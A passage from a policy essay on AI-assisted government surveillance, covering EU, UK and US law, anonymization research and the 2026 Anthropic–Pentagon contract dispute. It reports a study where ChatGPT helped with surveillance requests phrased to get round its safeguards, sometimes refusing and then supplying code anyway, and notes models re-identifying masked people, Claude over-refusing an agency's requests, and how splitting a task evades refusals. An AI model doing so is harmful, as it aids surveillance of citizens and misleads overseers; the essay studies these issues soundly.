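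A language model fits these stages badly. It can read the content of every message at the second stage, without a search term, and pass an analyst a conclusion instead of a message. An agency could describe that as automated filtering, which the court treats as less intrusive, even though the model has already done much of the examination. A good reading of the judgment would treat the question put to the model as a search term and require approval for it, but the court has not ruled on this.

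### Britain's lighter regime for public data

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence service generally needs a warrant from a minister, approved by a senior judge, to keep a bulk personal dataset. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". To decide whether a dataset qualifies, the service must consider the nature of the data, how far the people in it made it public themselves, whether an editor controlled its publication, and how widely it is known and used.

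The head of the agency, or someone acting for them, authorises such a dataset, and no minister needs to approve it. A judge must approve either the individual dataset or a category of datasets. Once the judge has approved a category, the agency can add more datasets of that kind without returning to the judge.

Agencies had complained that they needed the same warrant for news archives and encyclopaedia articles as for far more private records, which slowed their work, including training AI models. Their complaint was reasonable, because people lose little privacy when MI5 stores publicly available material such as an encyclopaedia.

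Social media posts are a harder case because the test looks at each dataset separately, so it can miss what a model would reveal by combining the posts with, say, a public list of local clubs. The law still requires the agency to show that keeping and examining the data is necessary and proportionate. A judge deciding whether to approve a category should therefore ask what the agency plans to combine it with.

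### The hypothetical city in Europe

If the hypothetical city were in Germany, its first legal problem would be buying the file. The file would be personal data in the city's hands, and people did not give apps their location for political screening. The city would therefore need a law that allowed it to obtain and reuse the data.

The analysis would be even harder to defend. A list of likely protest organisers reveals political opinions, so it counts as sensitive data even though about 96 percent of the names may be wrong. The exception for data that people have made public themselves could cover, at most, organisers who had announced their own role. If police ran the programme, they would need facts pointing to a danger to life or something equally important, and a peaceful protest does not pose such a danger.

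Reviewers with less than two minutes for each name would be unlikely to make the list lawful. If officers visited whoever was on it, a court could follow the SCHUFA case and treat the list itself as the decision. The city would also have to assess the programme's risks and, if high risks remained, consult the data protection authority, all before the programme began.

The AI Act might do little to stop the city's plan. The ban on predicting crimes does not cover predictions of lawful protest, and profiling people to find organisers is not clearly part of detecting crime. The Act's ban on social scoring might apply if the city treated people on the list badly in other contexts, for example when they applied for housing. To cover the plan, legislators would need to add the prediction of lawful political activity to the Act.

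The city could also break the law. In 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, the news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany, which a data broker gave them as a free sample. European law gives residents much better grounds for a complaint than US law does, but they still have to find out about the programme, and a regulator has to act.

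### Objections from police and privacy groups

Police argue that the German threshold comes too late, because they need analysis to discover a danger. Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, calls it "wahnsinnig" (crazy) to forgo modern technology for preventing crime (Schalamon, 2026, *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software*). The Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis can find clues that less intrusive methods would not find as effectively.

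The court also lets police act earlier if the law limits which data and methods they may use. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of this. A law could, for example, let police search convicted burglars' records on weaker grounds to find links between break-ins, while excluding data on victims and witnesses. Police who want a lower threshold have a better case for a narrow law like this than for an exception to the judgment.

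Privacy groups have the opposite complaint, that courts legitimize mass surveillance by setting conditions for it. One judge in *Big Brother Watch* warned in a separate opinion that the ruling opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. Agencies can learn to treat the conditions as a checklist. But the conditions also ended Hamburg's power before its police had used it, and without them a court would have to choose between banning all bulk analysis and leaving it to governments.

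The national security exclusions are a stronger ground for complaint. The police directive and the AI Act could apply when a police force uses a model to analyse records, but not when a security service uses the same model on the same records. Governments reply that security services have their own statutes and overseers, and that EU treaties leave national security to each country. The quality of protection therefore depends on the country, and legislators should check whether their intelligence law covers the analysis of data or only its collection.

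## Choosing rules that still work when a model does the searching

A law that covers data analysis can still fail if its rules assume that a person does the searching, as most safeguards in US intelligence work do. They were designed for an analyst who reads slowly, types in a name and asks permission to learn another name. Just Security argues that Congress should require agencies to show that these safeguards still work when a model is in use. Auditors need to know what a failure would look like to check whether an agency has shown this.

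### Retention limits

Agencies may keep information about Americans past the usual five years if a senior official states in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. The limit works partly because writing reasons takes time. Analysts can't review everything, so a lot of the information reaches its deletion date.

A model can write a plausible reason for keeping every record. An official still has to sign each one, but someone who signs 2,000 in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Just Security adds that analysts may keep more records on their own initiative, in case a model later finds a connection they missed.

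An auditor would see the share of records deleted on time fall after the model came into use, and the number of approvals per official rise. A sample of the written reasons would probably repeat the same phrases.

A cap on extensions, such as 200 records a year for each official, would force officials to choose the records that matter. The drawback is that an agency might delete a message that would have exposed a spy if kept into its seventh year. The deletion rule should also cover anything the model made from the records, because otherwise a profile could remain after the messages behind it are deleted.

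### Masked names

Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the analyst needs it and records the request. A model that reads several reports about USP1 may work out the name from the person's job, travel and contacts, and no request will appear in any log.

Masking gave little protection in the tests by Wen and Li. On their artificial interviews, it cut the models' average success at identifying people only from 75 to 62 percent. Telling the models not to identify anyone cut it to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. In 58 percent of those cases, the answer still described the person, for example by occupation and employer, which might be enough for an analyst to identify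 them.

One sign of failure is that someone reads a report about a masked person and soon afterward searches for a named person, without having requested the name. An auditor could also plant reports about volunteers and count how often the system names them.

A better rule would treat an inferred name as an unmasking, so an analyst would need approval before the system showed it. Agencies could also remove other identifying details along with names, but the reports would be less informative.

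### Query rules

FBI agents must get approval and record a reason when they search Section 702 data for a particular American. Asking a model an open-ended question about the data may trigger neither requirement.

A tool much simpler than an AI model has already bypassed the rules on searches. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes a filter that let FBI agents pick from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read their communications. The FBI did not count choosing from the list as a search, so agents probably skipped the approvals and written reasons that searches require. The Justice Department did not audit what they did.

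The department learned of the filter in August 2024, but the FBI didn't switch it off until early 2025. The department told the surveillance court it had no historical data to check whether the searches were proper. According to the Brennan Center, the public learned of the problem from a court opinion issued in March 2025. The FBI's published figures for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums, and the fall since 2022 may be smaller than it looks.

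The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more positive. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the board found that the FBI complied with the latest query rules 98.5 percent of the time and now records use of the filter. The board also worried that the rules had made agents reluctant to run proper searches. But a compliance rate covers only what officials recognise as a search, so it would have left out use of the filter until the FBI recognised it as one.

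The surveillance court has since ordered the agencies to redesign their filter tools to follow the rules on searches for Americans, according to talking points quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The opinion is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order covers language models. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the opinion.

A model that turns one question into hundreds of searches could also multiply the damage from a single mistake. FBI "batch jobs", in which an agent runs many search terms in one action, carry a similar risk, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that many improper FBI searches came from them.

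An auditor can detect when a rule fails by comparing the approved searches with the records the model opened. If officials approved searches for 50 Americans and the model retrieved the messages of 3,000, the rule is not working. A replacement rule should require approval for the question itself and a count of every person whose messages the model retrieves. Agencies could count everyone even if, as they would argue, they often do not know who is American.

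### Purpose limits

A supervisor can compare a typed name with the case file, but has much less to check when the query is an open question such as "What are these people angry about?" That question could be equally useful to a counterterrorism analyst, an immigration officer or a campaign strategist.

An auditor could show reviewers a question without its stated purpose and ask what it was for. If they regularly cannot tell, the questions are too broad. Another warning sign is the same output appearing in the files of unrelated cases.

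Software design may limit the purposes of searches better than officers' statements do. In 2021, the FBI's system searched Section 702 data along with other files unless an agent opted out, and the bureau reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans. After the bureau made agents opt in, the number fell to about 200,000 the next year, according to Just Security. Other changes may have contributed, but the size of the drop suggests that many agents had never needed the data.

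A model could likewise have no access to a database until an officer selects it for an approved question. But officers could not explore the data freely, and an unexpected threat would require a new approval.

### Comparing the replacements

Deleting data, or never collecting it, protects it from analysis by better models and misuse by later governments. Investigators may later need the missing records, but that risk is low for data that has never helped solve a case. An agency should therefore have to cite specific cases that a dataset helped solve before keeping it.

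A rule could require an agency to get a judge's warrant before searching data, even if it obtained the data lawfully. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that collecting Section 702 data and searching it are separate events under the Fourth Amendment. In 2025 the trial court held that a search for an American requires a warrant, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The judge relied on a 2014 ruling that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look inside it. The surveillance court has taken a different view.

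Officials object that warrants would overwhelm agents and courts. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in touch with a target. By the government's figures, this would cut the number of applications by 62 to 98 percent, leaving roughly 150 to 2,800 for the 7,413 searches reported for 2025. Warrants might also make agents more willing to search. FBI employees told the inspector general about "audit fatigue", a reluctance to search because of the paperwork and the risk of discipline. Just Security argues that an agent whose warrant application failed would face no consequence beyond the denial.

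The proposals suit searches for a named person. An open question names nobody, so the law would have to specify what an application to ask one must contain, such as the crime, the period and the records the model may read.

A rule that treats an inference as a search would apply whenever a system produced a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, whatever the officer had typed. The rule would be unworkable if it covered every inference, because a translation program may have to guess a speaker's sex to choose the right grammar. It could work if it covered only listed subjects, such as politics, religion, health and identity, and only inferences that the system stores or shows to someone. It would still not cover inferences that influence a model's answer without appearing in it.

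A useful log for an outside auditor would contain the question, the searches the model ran, the records it opened, its answer and the model version. The auditor would need this record because asking the question again may produce a different answer. The log would itself contain conclusions about people, so it would need strict access rules and a deletion date. It would also be too long to read in full, so the auditor would have to examine samples.

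The auditor must also be able to survive a dispute with the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the oversight board as gutted and unable to issue critical reports. The board published its findings on FBI compliance this year, but they were largely favourable.

**Minimum precision.** Requiring a precision of, say, 90 percent would stop the city from acting on a list that is 4 percent right. The agency would have to measure precision for each model, because confidence scores mean different things in different models. In Wen and Li's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 percent of the time when it called its confidence "very high" but only 44 percent when it called it "high". For six stronger setups, the gap in accuracy between the two labels was 7 to 22 percentage points. The rule does not help when nobody can check the answers, and it would not stop the use of an accurate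 list of the council's critics.

**Notice and a right to challenge.** People who receive notice can correct errors that an agency cannot see. For example, a wrongly flagged voter can produce a passport. Notice is much less useful against a prediction. It can also warn a real suspect, so the law should let a judge delay it.

Published counts are easy to produce, but they depend on definitions. The FBI's figure for 2023, 57,094, approximates the number of people searched for, whereas earlier figures counted searches, so part of the apparent fall came from the new method. When a model does the searching, the useful numbers are the number of people whose records it read, the number it flagged, and the number of flagged people whom officials acted against.

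Deletion and warrants can prevent a harmful analysis, while logs and counts mostly reveal one afterwards. An agency that offers only logs and counts therefore provides much less protection.

### Rewriting text

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether rewriting can protect people whose words an organisation wants to publish or share. The researchers applied several protection methods to 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an AI agent had apparently identified the speaker. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure how useful the protected interviews remained, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with points from the interview and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

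| Protection | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| Rewriting the details that could identify this speaker | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
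| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59% |

Masking keeps the interviews nearly as useful, and *Redakto* (2026) also reports that automatic redaction reduces usefulness only slightly in most cases. But masking leaves most of the context that identifies people. The best method used a model with web search to find the risky details in each interview, then rewrote only those, which reduced usefulness by about a quarter. It isn't guaranteed to work against a stronger model. The researchers also had to measure success against their own expert-reviewed matches, because the speakers had not confirmed their identities.

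Some personal traits are harder to hide than others. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting artificial online comments cut GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring personal traits from 71 to about 28 percent. With a weaker model as the attacker, accuracy fell from 74 to 7 percent for location, but only from 51 to 41 percent for income.

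Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, tried to anonymize text while preserving what the writer meant to communicate. Overall accuracy at inferring personal details fell from 65 to 35 percent, and the text kept a usefulness score of 0.92 out of 1. But accuracy on income was 74 percent before and 75 percent after. A company that rewrites its users' messages should therefore not promise that it has hidden their finances.

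Yan and colleagues also pushed accuracy below 5 percent on several open models by adding text that makes a model refuse to answer. They needed the models' internal probabilities to find that text, and an agency could delete it. Rewriting can protect people when an organisation releases text, but an agency that wants to identify them has no reason to rewrite its own files.

### Differential privacy

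Differential privacy protects the people behind a statistic by adding random noise to it. Suppose a city publishes the number of phones that visited a clinic last week, and the true number is 41. A man who knows that 40 other people went can work out that his neighbour went too. If the city adds a random number to the total, he can no longer be sure.

A setting called epsilon (ε) controls the amount of noise. With the standard method for a count, the average error is 1/ε. Any published figure is at most e^ε times as likely with the neighbour in the data as without her. The table shows how sure the man could become if he first thought the chance was 50 percent.

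| ε | Average error in the count | Highest certainty he could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.995% |

An error of 10 would spoil a count of 41 but make no practical difference to a count of 20,000 commuters. Each release also weakens the protection. Ten separate totals at ε = 0.1 can reveal as much as one at ε = 1, so the publisher needs a fixed budget for total ε. A vendor's claim of differential privacy guarantees very little unless the vendor states ε and what it covers.

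The random word replacement in the rewriting test was a form of differential privacy applied to each word. It failed because an interview consists of details about one person, which the noise has to hide.

The method suits questions about many people. Anthropic's Clio system uses models to summarise Claude conversations, group them, drop small groups and check the results for private details. These steps may help, but they provide no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) offers an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee that does not depend on how the model behaves.

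The design in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) is easy to audit. The system first releases noisy totals, and a model then describes only those totals in words. The model cannot leak a conversation at that stage because it never receives one. However, rare topics tend to disappear, including some that a safety team would most like to find.

### Coarser location data

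Random errors large enough to protect the Japanese phone users also spoiled the data for analysis. Mishra and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced some locations with random ones, and when they scrambled the map while preserving the number of people in each kind of area.

Rounding positions to larger areas makes it harder to find someone's exact address, but it does not hide their routine. Thees and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even the rough locations in phone companies' call records can be distinctive enough to identify people. A city that wants to plan bus routes should publish totals for journeys between districts, with random noise added, and delete the individual trails. Planners could then no longer follow one traveller through several changes of bus, which they sometimes want to do.

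### A checklist for the city

The city's plan fails the first two questions below, which is reason enough to drop it. The other questions would still matter for a narrower programme, such as searching one violent group's messages under a warrant.

1. Can the city do without the data? Yes. The police can ask a judge for a warrant against any group they suspect of planning violence.
2. Would a judge approve the question? Probably not, because organising a protest is not a crime.
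3. Would less detailed data be enough? No. Noisy district totals cannot name organisers, and naming them is the purpose of the plan.
4. How many people's records will the model read? All 1 million.
5. Will the log include the model's searches and inferences, and can someone outside the police read it? The city should not start until both answers are yes.
6. What precision has the city measured with the model it will use? It has measured none, and a plausible estimate is 4 percent.
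7. When will the city delete the records, the list and the model's notes? It needs a fixed date that officials cannot extend in bulk.
8. How can a resident get off the list? She would have to learn that she was on it and then prove that she will not organise a protest, which she cannot do.

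## Weighing limits set by AI companies

If the city went ahead despite failing the checklist, it would still need a company to supply the language model. Most large AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models, and some forbid mass surveillance. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether such a ban can hold against a government.

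### The Anthropic dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

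In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

It is less clear what the Pentagon wanted to do with Americans' data. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, partly supported this account on a podcast. According to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, he complained that Anthropic did not want the department to "bulk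 collect public information on people" with its AI. But he told Pirate Wires that mass surveillance was "not our business". This is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to be free to analyse such data in bulk, but not that it planned to monitor particular Americans.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

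### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted in her order that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

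The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other statute, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

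In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court ruled on whether a ban on mass surveillance is good policy. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, so even her ruling protects a company only from punishment for speaking out and does not oblige the government to accept the company's terms. If the Washington ruling stands, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms also risks exclusion from sensitive military work. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

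### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argued that Americans did not need Anthropic's protection. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If that is true, Anthropic's clause mainly gave a private company a say in whether the government was obeying the law.

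Michael also argued that the clause was undemocratic. He said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier with different politics could also forbid work that most voters support.

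Michael's practical concern was dependence on a single supplier. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, and he told Fortune (2026) that he feared it might fail or refuse a request in the middle of a conflict. He also stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could phone the company to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, but a commander would have good reason to dislike having to ask a company for permission.

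Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI. His example was purchased data, which AI can assemble into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The company rejected the Pentagon's proposed compromise, telling CBS News that the wording would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

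Anthropic has the better argument about purchased data, because the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not cover such data. The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should decide. On a Brookings podcast, the legal scholar Stephanie Pell called the dispute "a terrible way to make public policy". Amodei largely agrees, and has said it is "Congress's job" to deal with AI and domestic surveillance (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026).

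However, a company that declines to sell a service is not making law, because the government can still buy from someone else. The Pentagon's fear of a veto was reasonable while it depended on one supplier, but by May it had agreements with eight others.

### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting. The main terms, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that critics noticed "private information" might not include data bought from brokers.

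Under additional wording that OpenAI published on 2 March, its models may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired "personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That exclusion would probably not cover US Special Operations Command, which is not an intelligence agency but has reportedly bought location data, so the clause on purchased data matters more there.

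In May the Pentagon announced that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI's contract contains stricter terms, and the others may too, but the only limit in the announcement is that the use be lawful.

These contracts don't bind the hypothetical city, but a supplier could put the same wording in a contract with it.

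| Wording | Would it stop the city's plan? |
|---|---|
| Any lawful use | No, wherever the purchase is lawful |
| No unconstrained monitoring of private information (OpenAI, February) | Probably not. The city could argue that data on the open market is not private and that its question about protests is a constraint |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (OpenAI, March) | Yes, if the phone records count as identifiable |
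| No mass surveillance of Americans (Anthropic) | Probably, although the city could argue that analysing purchased data is not surveillance |

OpenAI's amended wording is the clearest of the four on purchased data. The city would have to argue that records without names are not "identifiable", and the Swiss location study is good evidence against that.

The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose the city buys the same file to plan bus routes and asks the model to describe any unusual patterns. The model reports that 40 phones gather at a union office every Thursday night. The city could say it had kept to the contract because it did not set out to monitor the union, but it would now have the information. Tech Policy Press raises the same question about Americans whose records are incidentally included in large datasets. Section 702 has the same gap, since it forbids only the intentional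 targeting of Americans.

The amended wording also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". A government lawyer could read this as banning only what is already illegal, though the explicit mention of purchases suggests a broader ban. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so that a later change in the law would not loosen it. Outsiders can't confirm this from the published extracts, which give a version date for a weapons directive but only the names and years of enactment of the surveillance statutes.

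### What a company can see

Anthropic could not have enforced its ban when Claude ran on classified systems, because its restrictions were purely contractual and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The version of Claude for national security users scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, because it undermined the claim that the company might interfere with military operations. It also meant the Pentagon could have broken the contract without Anthropic finding out.

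OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own software to detect prohibited uses, and involves staff with security clearances. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms. These safeguards are stronger than a promise, if they work. But a request to summarise one phone's movements looks much the same whether the owner is a foreign soldier or a teacher in Ohio. The software would need to identify whose records they were and count how many similar requests the customer had made. No outsider has published a test of whether it can do this.

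A case involving Microsoft had shown a year earlier that a cloud company may know little about a customer's surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had since 2022 been storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters found that the Israeli military held about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, although not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. Sources in the unit said officers had used the stored calls to find grounds for detaining people, to blackmail them and to research bombing targets. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data.

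Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 it announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports it hired outside lawyers for another review, which examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages but not the customer's files. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to certain storage and AI services but continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

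Smith acknowledged that the journalists had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments are valuable, since few people would want Microsoft to read a hospital's files to check for misuse. But they meant that the company did not act until about three years after the project began, and then only because people inside the unit had talked to reporters. Microsoft's decision ended only its own part in the surveillance. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to store them with Amazon instead.

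### Whether models refuse

Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, which could help where a company cannot see what its customers do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) tested ChatGPT's refusals between March and May 2026 with 110 requests for help with surveillance. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 phrased to get round its safeguards. Some answers declined the request and then supplied instructions or code anyway, so counting refusals would understate how much help the model gave.

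The study shows that an official with no special skill could get useful help with many surveillance tasks from ChatGPT. Its figures don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because the researchers chose the requests, adjusted their approach after a pilot, and tested only one product through its public website. Some requests could also have innocent purposes, such as setting up a face recognition system with several cameras.

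More refusals would not necessarily be better, and Michael's fear of a model refusing in a crisis has some basis. In 2025 a general version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

Refusal is an especially weak safeguard against mass analysis, because each request can look harmless. A model can only refuse a purpose that is apparent from its instructions or the material it is given. In the city's programme, one copy of the model would summarise a phone's movements, another would compare summaries, and a third would rank the results. None of them would need to be told that the city wanted to find protest organisers.

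### Accounts that companies have banned

Companies can see much more on their consumer services. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a social media monitoring tool. According to Hussain and Vincent, the tool was designed to find human rights demonstrations and send the results to Chinese authorities. The users had also asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. Later that year OpenAI banned accounts whose users wanted help with proposals for tracking Uyghurs.

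Such reports are good evidence that people try to use commercial models for surveillance and that companies sometimes catch them. Readers can't tell from the reports what share the companies catch, because nobody can count the accounts that escaped notice. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Banning an account may not stop the project. OpenAI's investigators believed the monitoring tool itself ran on a version of Meta's Llama, a model anyone can download.

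### Why a determined agency can get round the limits

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see how they use it or take it back. Zaman and Garimella used a downloadable model, Llama 3.3, to infer people's country and gender from their ChatGPT histories. Llama 3.3 is weaker than the best commercial models, but where it is good enough, an agency can do the analysis without a company's permission.

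Competition weakens the limits too. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and the May agreements suggest that he was largely right. A company that refuses loses the revenue and may change little, so it is strongly tempted to accept. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

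Company limits also protect only the people they name. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Scott cites a New Yorker report that Anthropic was willing to let agencies analyse Section 702 data, which includes Americans' messages. The ban would not protect foreigners, and it might not protect Americans who wrote to them.

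### What company limits can still do

A company's refusal has the most effect when few others can do the work. Anthropic had leverage in early 2026 because Claude was the only model cleared for classified use. The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the blacklisting. In April, news reports cited in Lin's order said the NSA was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The Pentagon's agreements with eight other companies have since reduced Anthropic's leverage.

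The public also learned from the dispute that the Pentagon's definition of surveillance leaves out purchased data. The official inventories do not disclose this, and few voters would otherwise have known it. Criticism then led OpenAI to add a clause on purchased data to its contract within three days. A legislator can put that clause in a statute, which would bind every supplier and also cover models that an agency runs itself.

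Company limits are more useful against a customer like the city, which has no classified network. If the city used a model through a company's cloud, the company could notice that one customer had submitted a million movement histories, even without reading them. The city could switch to a rival or download a model, but that would take money and skilled staff, and the council might ask why the first supplier had withdrawn.

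The supplier's policy staff should therefore write a specific clause. It could forbid the city to use the model to infer, intentionally or not, the political activity or beliefs of anyone the city could identify, wherever the records came from. An exception for searches under a warrant would let police investigate a group planning violence. The clause should let an outside auditor read the logs, so the company need not rely on the city's word or a journalist's sources. It should also require the city to delete everything the model produced if the city breaks the terms, because the police would still have the list after the company cut off the service.
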